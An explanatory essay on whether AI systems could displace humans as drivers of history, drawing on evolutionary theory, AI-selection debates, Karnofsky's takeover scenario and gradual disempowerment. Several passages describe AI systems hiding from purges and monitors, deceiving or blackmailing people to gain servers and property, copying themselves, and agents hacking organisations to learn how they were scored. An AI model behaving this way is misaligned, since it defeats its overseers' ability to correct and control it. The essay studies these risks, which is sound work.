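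Suppose a thermostat switches its heater on only when the room is below 21 degrees. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is below 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always update consistently. After the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its new belief includes every condition that its old belief and the reading leave open. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense.

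But the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, while a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The theorem covers both, so it can't by itself show that a successful agent is sophisticated. Virgo and colleagues accept this and add that the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent, since a different observer could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system.

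*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead measures how much shorter a description of the world's output can be when the regulator is switched on. The more bits this saves, the less likely the regulator and the world are to share little information. But sharing information is a weaker property than being able to predict what will happen next.

### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve many different goals must contain a world model. A world model is information that can be used to predict how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

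Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states. The agent can see the current state completely, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. They make no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

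The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Imagine offering the agent a bent coin and a choice of two goals, which are to get more than *k* heads in *n* tosses, or to get *k* or fewer. A competent agent will tend to choose the likelier goal, so the value of *k* at which it switches reveals how bent the coin is. Richens and colleagues use either-or goals like this to estimate every transition probability in the environment. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, then

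|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an event has a probability of one half and an agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.24 of the truth when the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals. With 101 sub-goals it is within 0.075, and with 1,001 it is within 0.024. Agents that are competent over longer sequences of sub-goals must therefore have more accurate models.

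The guarantee is poor for rare events. With 101 sub-goals and the same failure rate, the error for a one-in-a-hundred event can be as large as about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could meet this standard of competence without knowing that the event was possible. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to steer history, because rare events such as pandemics have large effects.

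The theorem also has an exception for myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. But the theorem's conclusion seems to hold for agents that are less reliable than the theorem requires. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered models with low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

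The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Its assumptions also fit history badly, because nobody observes the whole state of the world and some states cannot be reached from others. Extinct species, for example, do not come back.

Even where the theorem applies, it implies only that capable agents have similar knowledge. For example, a doctor and a poisoner need much the same knowledge of the human body. An environment that selects for accurate world models could therefore contain many agents that agree about how the world works but want completely different things.

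### No niche before the organism

All of these arguments assume that the problem exists before the agent that solves it. Lewontin's main objection was that in nature it usually doesn't. In ecology, an organism's niche is its way of life and everything in its surroundings that affects it. If evolution fits organisms to niches, some niches must exist before anything occupies them. But there are infinitely many ways to divide the world into imaginary niches. We can describe a niche for grass-eating snakes, for example, though no snake lives by eating grass. Without an actual organism, nothing distinguishes a real problem from the imaginary ones.

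Space scientists met this difficulty when they looked for life on Mars. Their lander dropped Martian soil into a nutrient broth suited to microbes from Earth. The mixture gave off carbon dioxide rapidly and then stopped. A strange organism may have flourished and then poisoned itself, or the cause may have been unexpected chemistry. The designers could not specify the niche of Martian life because they knew of no Martian organisms. People who predict which kinds of AI agent an economy will favour have a similar problem. Few people in 1980 would have predicted that consultants would help websites rank higher in search results, because web search engines did not yet exist.

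Organisms also determine which parts of the world matter to them. A phoebe, a small American bird, uses dried grass in its nest, so the supply of grass is part of its niche. Organisms change the world physically too. Trees alter the soil they grow in, and grazing animals alter the mix of plants they feed on.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen found that a group's risk of extinction was roughly constant however long it had existed. If natural selection steadily improved the fit between species and their environments, one might expect older groups to be at less risk. Van Valen concluded that selection mostly helps species keep up with surroundings that are always getting worse for them, and named this the Red Queen hypothesis after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in the same place. Lewontin thought the hypothesis explained a lot about small changes but not the great expansions of life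 onto land and into the air, which look like organisms discovering unused opportunities.

Physics does set some problems in advance. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and anything that flies has to generate lift. Lewontin's objection is much stronger where the problem consists mainly of other agents and what they produce, as it does in most of politics and economics.

### Organisms that change the problem

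Lewontin later expressed his objection in a pair of equations, which Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reproduce. Let *O* stand for the organism and *E* for its environment. Lewontin thought that standard evolutionary theory described them like this:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

Lewontin argued that organisms change their environment as well as responding to it and to their own state. He replaced *g*(*E*), where the environment changes by itself, with *g*(*O*, *E*), where its changes also depend on organisms. Biologists often picture evolution as a climb towards the peaks of a landscape, where height represents fitness. *Moving away from misleading metaphors* compares crossing the landscape, on Lewontin's view, to walking on a trampoline, because organisms change its shape as they move. The travellers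 in Alchian's story also change their environment if people open petrol stations where there is traffic. The first few travellers on a road can then affect whether anyone can use it later.

Biologists now call this process niche construction. It can weaken selection as well as redirect it. *Anolis* lizards move to warmer places when they are cold, which reduces the pressure to evolve bodies that tolerate cold, according to *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*.

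The standard human example is the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, which all babies have but only some adults keep. The genetic variants that let adults keep it are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming, and the farming came first. By keeping cattle for their own reasons, people changed which genes their descendants would inherit. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* reports that some researchers think earlier human societies also created much of the selection that shaped later human minds.

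Biologists agree that organisms do such things, but disagree about whether this calls for a new theory of evolution. In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014), Thomas Scott-Phillips and three other sceptics debate the question with Kevin Laland, a leading advocate of niche construction theory. The sceptics regard dairy farming as an environmental change, like a shift in the climate. In their view, it altered which genes were advantageous, and ordinary natural selection then spread those genes. Laland replies that a climate does not respond to the genes it selects, whereas farming and lactose tolerance could reinforce each other over many generations. He argues that treating farming as a background condition leaves out the cause of the whole episode.

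They also disagree about whether niche construction systematically improves the fit between organisms and their environments. The sceptics point out that organisms often damage their own surroundings. Parasites competing inside a host, for example, may extract so much that they kill it. Laland answers that niche construction must help the constructor on average in the short term, or selection and learning would eliminate it, although effects that build up over generations may be harmful. The sceptics respond that even if this is right, the argument would not apply to effects on other species.

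Fromhage and Houston defend the view that organisms adapt to environments and never the reverse. They deny that biologists ever believed Lewontin's first pair of equations, since Darwin wrote a book about how earthworms transform the soil they live in. They also think his second pair looks more symmetrical than it is. Only the organism's equation involves natural selection, which accumulates changes that increase fitness. The environment changes too, but no comparable process adapts it to the organism.

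Fromhage and Houston illustrate this with beavers, whose building skills fit a landscape of streams without dams. If people filled the landscape with ready-made dams, the ability to build them would become useless, and selection would probably remove it if it reduced fitness at all. Dams therefore don't improve the fit between beavers and their surroundings. For this reason, they define the environment as everything that determines how traits affect fitness, including the beavers' own current traits. They also dispute the claim that adaptation needs a fixed target, as a key needs a lock, by pointing out that a shoe and a foot can fit each other better over time even though the foot stretches the shoe.

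Fromhage and Houston show that evolution can produce well-designed organisms even while organisms are changing their environment. This is a good defence of the theory of adaptation, but it leaves the historical question open because those changes may still be large. A beaver dam can turn a meadow into a lake and drown its plants, whether or not biologists classify the dam as an evolutionary process in its own right.

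### Replaceable agents

If agents are only solutions, they are replaceable. If a successful firm, ruler or AI system disappeared, the environment would soon favour a similar one. The environment would therefore drive history in the causal and explanatory senses, though it would not steer anything. On this view, replacing human decision-makers with AI systems would change who did the work but not the results very much, as long as the environment stayed the same.

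Agents can drive history if they change the problems that their environment sets. They do this when equally competent substitutes would have left a different environment behind. Two navigators who bring a ship safely into the same harbour are interchangeable. But several solutions may be good enough to survive, and the choice between them can determine the next problem. Two governments might both win a war, for example, but if one then founds a federation and the other an empire, their successors will face different problems for generations.

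Agents can also be replaceable individually but influential as a group. The genetic history of Europe would probably have been much the same if one early dairy farmer had given up cattle, but it would have been different if none had ever kept them. Similarly, AI systems might together change the conditions under which people and companies succeed, even if each system had so many close substitutes that switching it off would make almost no difference. An investigator who examined the systems one at a time would miss their collective effect.

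The dairy farmers drove genetic change without steering it. Steering by niche construction means altering an environment to affect which agents later succeed in it. Legislators do this when they write competition law or decide who may own a bank, though they often misjudge the result.

### An environment built for machines

Humans could lose their place in an environment that AI systems built, but only if designs can spread there without benefiting any people. If robots design and construct a block of flats, for example, it is still a human niche as long as the company that owns the robots will go bankrupt unless people want to live there.

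In Ashby's terms, people can live only while variables such as their temperature and oxygen supply stay within limits. An environment would stop favouring humans when the agents that shape it no longer lost anything by letting those variables go out of range. At present they would lose a great deal. AI companies need human customers, investors and technicians, and governments can restrict what they build. This connection is imperfect, since cigarettes have been profitable for a long time. It would become much weaker if AI systems got most of their resources by trading with one another, machines did all the maintenance, and people could no longer shut them down. (Whether AI systems would then evolve depends on Lewontin's separate conditions for natural selection.)

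Machines would not have to be hostile for this to happen, just as beavers drown plants without being hostile to them. Even the more favourable view of niche construction in the argument between Laland and the sceptics gives a reason to expect benefits only for the constructor. Other species may benefit by accident, as rats and pigeons have from cities. People might do well in the same way in a world that machines had built for themselves, but they would not decide how it was built.

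The speed of change would matter as well as its direction. Lewontin noted that a species can keep up with a changing environment only if it has enough heritable variation of the right kind. Humans have an advantage over moths because they can learn new skills within a lifetime, but training a doctor or an engineer takes years. If AI systems changed what the economy rewarded, and did so every few months, people might never catch up, even if each new version of the economy had some role they could have learned to fill given enough time.

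## Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection can act on any population that meets three conditions, even if its members have no genes and are not alive. In Lewontin's standard list, individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must survive and reproduce more than others. The peppered moths of industrial England met all three conditions. Some were black, black moths tended to have black offspring, and birds ate fewer black moths than pale ones. If AI systems also meet the conditions, their long-run character could depend on what helps them spread rather than on what anyone wanted.

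### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

AI systems vary because developers train them differently and customers give the same model different instructions and tools. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this variety to last, because armies, companies and private individuals want different things. In living things, variation begins with mutations and reshuffled genes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich write that computers copy files almost perfectly, so a program that merely copied itself would spread without evolving, as most computer viruses do. New AI variants mostly appear because people change the old ones on purpose, which Lewontin's conditions allow, since they don't specify where variation comes from.

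Inheritance is easy to find too. A developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or train a new model on an old one's answers, which is called distillation. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. But the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, thinks today's large language models mostly persist and improve without leaving descendants. On this view, a chatbot that its maker retrains every few months is more like a city that people keep rebuilding than a line of parents and offspring.

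AI systems also spread at different rates, because popular ones run on more computers and attract imitators. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Chrome won so many users that Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the technology behind Chrome. But Internet Explorer had owed some of its earlier success to Microsoft's monopoly. A model may likewise spread because its owner also sells the phones it runs on. Success of that kind doesn't depend on the model's traits, so it weakens natural selection.

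AI systems therefore meet the conditions, at least loosely. But selection can be real and still be weaker than deliberate design. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, separates the two. Let *z* be a measurable trait and *w* the number of successors that a system leaves, and let bars denote averages. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

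The covariance term is the effect of some systems leaving more successors than others. The expectation term is the effect of successors differing from the systems they came from. Suppose two equally common chatbots score 2 and 6 for flattery, and the one that scores 6 leaves three times as many successors. Selection alone would raise the average from 4 to 5. If developers also retrain every successor to score 2 points lower, the average falls to 3, so developers can reduce flattery even when selection favors it.

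### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks argues that developers will often fail to get the AI systems they want, because competition between companies and between armed forces will leave little room for careful design. He expects natural selection to largely determine which systems survive. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by their rivals. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon die out, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

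In Hendrycks's story, responsible companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. That agent has every option the others have, plus illegal ones, so it makes more money when breaking the law is profitable. The companies check their agents' work at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking is expensive. They then give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and competitors that refuse to do the same lose business. Eventually AI systems design the next AI systems, and people lose influence over what those are like. Some developers might build AI that cares about people, but he expects less scrupulous agents to outcompete it.

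Having more options isn't always an advantage, however. Many employers would rather hire a bookkeeper who would never consider stealing than a slightly cleverer one who might. If customers and courts can tell which agents obey the law, those agents may win more business. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can also help an AI system spread, so much depends on how well people can tell the difference. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition he describes.

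### How long selection would take

Even a modest advantage can transform a population within a lifetime if it lasts. Suppose that organisations run by AI hold 1 per cent of an economy's assets, and that their odds against everyone else grow by a constant proportion *s* each year. The odds are the AI-run share divided by the remaining share, so they start at 1/99. If *p* is the AI-run share after *t* years,

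*p*/(1 − *p*) = (1/99) × (1 + *s*)^*t*

The AI-run organisations hold half the assets when the odds reach 1, so the odds have to grow 99-fold. This takes about 48 years if the odds grow by 10 per cent a year, and about 7 if they double every year. In the slower case, most people might not notice for a long time, because the AI-run share would still be only 10 per cent after 25 years. It would then reach 50 per cent in the next 23.

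The size of AI-run organisations' advantage affects only how soon they come to dominate. The prediction that they will dominate depends on that advantage lasting while they grow, and it might not. They could do very well in software but then stall in businesses where customers want to deal with a person. Legislators might also act when the organisations' share reaches 10 per cent.

The calculation also treats the two kinds of organisation as entirely separate. But a firm run by people could buy the same AI and close the gap. It could also switch from one kind to the other at once by putting an AI in charge, which would make the AI-run share grow much faster than it could through selection alone.

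The time required also depends on the starting share. The slower case takes about 97 years if that share is one in ten thousand. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best variants are rare enough at first. This dependence on the starting share disappears when individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned. Since developers can build what one AI system has learned into the next, a calculation with fixed types may understate how quickly AI could adapt.

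If AI-run organisations all relied on the same model, they could all fail at once, which would slow their growth. If such a failure halved their odds once every ten years, they would need more than 150 years to reach half, instead of 48. If it cut their odds by two-thirds, they would never reach half, even though they outgrew everyone else in nine years out of ten.

AI systems could also hold half the assets without making the decisions, because people might own the organisations and replace the AI managers whenever they liked.

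### Breeders and ecosystems

Whether an advantage lasts depends partly on who decides which AI systems get copied. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and the systems that copy themselves best become common.

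Small ecosystems of this kind already exist. In a simulation called Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports that such digital worlds have produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites. The programs were very simple, so AI would not need to be more intelligent than people to cause trouble. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a virus that manipulates the mammals it infects.

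Müller and colleagues doubt that people can remain the breeders of AI systems. Developers select these systems for intelligence, which may make them harder to control, whereas farmers have mostly bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't have that effect.

Imperfect control also selects for the ability to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and one in a thousand is a variant that hides well. A purge deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. Only about 1 per cent of all the copies survive, but the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies rises 50-fold. The hidden variant then makes up about 5 per cent of the survivors, and 71 per cent after a second such purge.

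For this reason, the three scientists want humans to have absolute central control over the reproduction of AI, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. That standard is very hard to meet when anyone can download and copy some models. If people fail to act, Szathmáry warns, evolvable AI may replace or at least dominate humans, which would be a new major transition in the scheme he devised with Maynard Smith. Biologists count only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

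### The argument from domestication

Hendrycks's conclusion that AI will become selfish doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. It also requires selection to be blind, and at present people choose which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich counter Hendrycks with the example of dogs, which also meet Lewontin's conditions. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

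Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, but the danger then comes from what the breeders want. For example, people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Competition between breeders does not have to make their products more dangerous either. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and even its designers don't fully understand it. The harm also falls on different people. Passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives, whereas a company that buys AI labour keeps the savings and shares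 any loss of human influence with everybody else. Customers therefore have much less reason to punish AI developers for that loss.

Müller and colleagues object that no single group controls AI breeding. Users, hobbyists and criminals can all modify models with public weights, and they may select for addictiveness or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that selection by thousands of people with different tastes is still breeding, and that people bred dogs and crops in much the same way for most of history. He thinks the breeders' differences make it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere.

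The argument continued in the same journal in July 2026. Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but held that the three scientists had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders can judge a complex AI system only from the outside, so they may miss rare and catastrophic faults. They also cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They argued that, with so much at stake, people should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

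Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that precaution also has downsides. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. He added that dog breeders also judged animals from the outside for millennia, without knowing anything about genetics.

That is true, but a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for, whereas an AI system might work out what its developers are looking for and then hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection circular, because a system that schemes to survive selection must already be selfish. But a system with a goal that its developers would remove if they found it has a reason to hide that goal, even if the goal has nothing to do with its own survival. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside this kind of argument, which does not depend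 on evolution.

The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* describes how domesticated animals and plants sometimes escape and breed on their own. Boudry expects some AI systems will eventually do the same, by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That is some reason to doubt that feral AI systems would drive humans extinct, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would displace humans.

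### Who controls reproduction

Both sides think that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems. The two sides disagree about how firmly humans control AI reproduction and how long that control will last.

Companies decide which large models to train and release, but anyone with suitable computers can copy a model whose weights are public, and some AI systems have copied themselves in tests. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist, what produces new variants, what rewards some variants over others, and what the system can reach, such as web browsers or cloud computers. Rana and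 Singh would also require developers to record which systems descend from which, and would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own.

Whether people select AI systems matters more to who drives history than whether the selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich argue that superintelligent AI would probably plan its own evolution, which they give as a reason to doubt that natural selection will shape it. But if AI systems, rather than people, chose their successors, humans could lose their place as the main driver of history even without blind selection.

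People could also control every AI release and still have little choice, if competition determines which releases last, as it determines which decisions last among Alchian's firms.

Humans may also keep some influence over AI systems they no longer fully control. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a world in which AI lineages depend on people for help after failures. A self-directed system uses all its resources to copy itself, while an aligned one uses some of them to help people. Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage, because a more prosperous humanity can support its rivals just as well. But systems that share weights and computers can all fail together, and people then decide which ones to restore. If people favour the systems that helped them, helpfulness slows a lineage's growth in ordinary years but helps it recover after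 a shared failure.

In the basic model, selection stops favouring any helpfulness if people cannot distinguish helpful systems from others well enough, or if AI lineages become good enough at restoring themselves. Selection can itself produce both conditions. A lineage may do better by putting resources into repairing itself than by helping people. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and people who leave the checking to others still get most of the benefits.

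Harsh penalties are not a reliable solution. If the checks are imperfect, the penalties can favour systems that only look compliant. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

In the model, AI can retain some helpfulness, but too little to stop the human population from declining. This result depends on the assumptions that self-directed AI harms people and that AI affects them more as it becomes more abundant relative to them. If AI cannot restore itself at all, however, a shrinking human population in the model also weakens AI, which prevents AI from driving humans to extinction.

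### Humans and AI as one individual

Breeders and their animals remain separate, but evolution has sometimes merged separate organisms into one. The complex cells of plants and animals descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could merge in a similar sense. Szathmáry fears a different transition, in which AI replaces or dominates humans without merging with them.

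Even if humans and AI worked closely together, selection could act on their partnerships only if the partnerships themselves met Lewontin's conditions, which means they would have to vary, produce new partnerships and pass on their characteristics. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks a simple law could bring this about by requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new device for each child. The devices wouldn't need to reproduce by themselves, because parents would copy them. Rainey accepts that people have also evolved alongside hammers, but hammers, unlike AI devices, can't learn from their owners and respond to them.

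An experiment with bacteria illustrates how outside rules can make a partnership evolve. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every two days they picked half the wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, took over everywhere. When they picked the wells whose mixture was closest to yellow, selection among the wells overcame selection among the cells, and both colours were still there after 35 rounds. Rainey expects if such rules continue for long enough, the partners will evolve to depend on each other and the rules will become unnecessary.

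He calls transitions of this kind between humans and AI "imminently realizable". He may be right about the law, but adaptation would take much longer. The bacteria went through thirty-five rounds in ten weeks. The same number of human generations would take roughly 900 years, and AI will probably have changed beyond recognition long before then.

Companies might start to evolve by natural selection sooner. They vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a similar company. Competition would then favour the companies that most reliably produced others like themselves. People would get and keep jobs at these companies by following the AI's routines.

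If humans and AI did form such partnerships, it would still make sense to ask whether humans or non-humans drove history, if that meant asking which partner governed. Asking which of the two the combined individual really was would be no more useful than asking whether a plant cell is really an archaeon or a bacterium. The two microbes took on unequal roles. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

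In that case, changing the AI's goals would alter the coming centuries far more than changing people's goals, so humans would no longer be the main drivers of history under the ordinary causal test. The test fails only if neither partner's goals can change without the other's. That might happen if people formed all their wishes in conversation with an AI system that had learned from them since their birth. It would then be more useful to ask whether people could leave the partnership and whether their objections would change what it did.

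## Seizure, delegation and the case that people stay in charge

AI systems could displace people without merging with them or evolving by natural selection. Systems that pursue power and are capable enough could seize it by force or deception. People could also delegate power to AI piece by piece, with a sensible reason each time. Delegation requires only that people keep finding AI cheaper or more useful than other people.

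### Seizure

Many accounts of an AI takeover involve superintelligence, meaning a system so capable that it could invent overwhelming weapons or manipulate almost anyone. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. As an argument for displacement, his case looks like this:

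1. AI systems will be able to do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do from a computer.
2. Their numbers and resources will come to rival those of humanity.
3. They will want to end human control and will cooperate to do it.
4. People will not manage to shut them down before they have secure property, servers and weapons.
5. Therefore, AI systems will take control from humanity.

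In this essay, Karnofsky assumes that AI systems try to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason" and asks whether they would succeed. He does not argue for the third premise. The motive could come from natural selection, if Hendrycks is right about selfishness, or it could arise because more power helps with almost any ambitious goal.

The second premise depends on AI systems needing much more computing power to train than to run. Karnofsky drew on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. He estimated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

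The calculation divides the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year. If training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, the answer would be about 320 million copies. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, the answer would be only about three million, enough for a large army but too few to form a rival civilisation. But Karnofsky expects the population to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently.

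People can switch off servers, so a rebellion noticed early would probably fail. Karnofsky expects AI systems to behave well at first, while companies and armies put more and more of them to work. Human revolutionaries likewise tend to avoid hopeless attacks until many of them can act at once. Meanwhile, the systems would look for somewhere safe to operate. They might use money, tricks or blackmail to get people to rent property for them, so the authorities would see only ordinary human tenants. They might also take over a company's servers while sending its managers false reports of profitable work. From such a base they could make money, build robots, develop weapons and break into other computers, until governments hesitated to attack it.

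If rival companies and governments each had their own AI systems, those systems might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people. That is true, but his objection depends heavily on the systems cooperating, and those with different makers and goals could have good reasons to betray one another. Copies of a single model would conspire more easily, because they would probably have similar goals and could predict each other's actions.

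In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI revealed that its system had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined that attack, and that agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They seemed mostly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. So large numbers of AI agents can cooperate against their makers' wishes, but these agents weren't trying to overthrow anyone.

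Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and described the risk as unusually ambiguous.

### Delegation

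Delegation could displace people even if no AI system ever rebelled. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI. Their argument comes to this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
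3. AI will replace much of that work and thought, because organisations that replace people will outcompete those that don't.
4. As this happens, the systems will have less reason to serve people, and votes, purchases and protests will have less effect.
5. A loss of influence in one area will make it harder for people to keep their influence in the others.
6. Therefore, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

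In the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues claim only that existing institutions meet human needs to a degree that AI could reduce, not that these institutions are just. The second premise contains their most important idea, that people have influence simply because they are necessary. People easily overlook this influence because no society has ever managed without them.

In the economy, workers can strike or leave. They also spend their wages on things like food and housing, so companies make money by providing these. If AI does most of the work, wages will buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and companies may do better by selling to other companies that AI runs. People could still become much richer. If their income grew by 3 per cent a year in an economy growing by 10 per cent, after thirty years they would earn about 2.4 times as much, but their share of spending would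 have fallen to about 14 per cent of what it was at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if people could no longer afford what they needed, perhaps because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too, because songs, customs and beliefs have needed human minds to carry them. A belief that killed everyone who adopted it would soon disappear. Less deadly but still harmful customs, such as foot-binding and duelling, lasted for centuries until people ended them by persuading one another and changing the law. AI can now write, select and recommend cultural material, so ideas could spread because they suit AI systems or because they exploit human weaknesses. People might also find it harder to end harmful customs if AI systems produced most of what they read and heard.

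States need people to pay taxes, work as officials and serve as soldiers, and people can refuse to do any of these. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so can ignore their citizens more easily. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, the coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Robot soldiers would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to.

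Norway is a counterexample. It discovered a great deal of oil in 1969 and remained democratic, so a state can go on serving its citizens when it depends less on their taxes, at least if it already has good institutions. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, so its history doesn't show how a state would behave if it needed nobody.

Elections could continue throughout this process. AI systems would draft the policies and select the information that voters used to choose between them, and few people would understand the policies well enough to object. People would then be sovereign in roughly the way that the British monarch is. Every act of Parliament needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

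The losses could also reinforce each other. Companies with hardly any employees can still lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has a strong reason to listen. Voters might not object if AI had shaped their opinions.

### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, thinks many people in the AI industry privately expect human primacy to end. In a November 2026 essay for Hyperdimensional, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, he calls this expectation the "silent consensus". Not all of them think this outcome would be good, but they think it is inevitable, or at least can't describe a convincing alternative.

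Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step back. If the same thing happened everywhere, people might still live very well, but they would lose authority over the economy even though nobody wanted them to.

Ball points out that no other species seriously competes with humans for control of resources, so humans collectively have primacy even though there is no "we" that decides what humanity does. This is his answer to people who say that humans don't control the world now and so have no control to lose. It is a good answer if driving history means making the largest difference to it, but it doesn't show that humans steer history, and Ball doesn't claim that they do.

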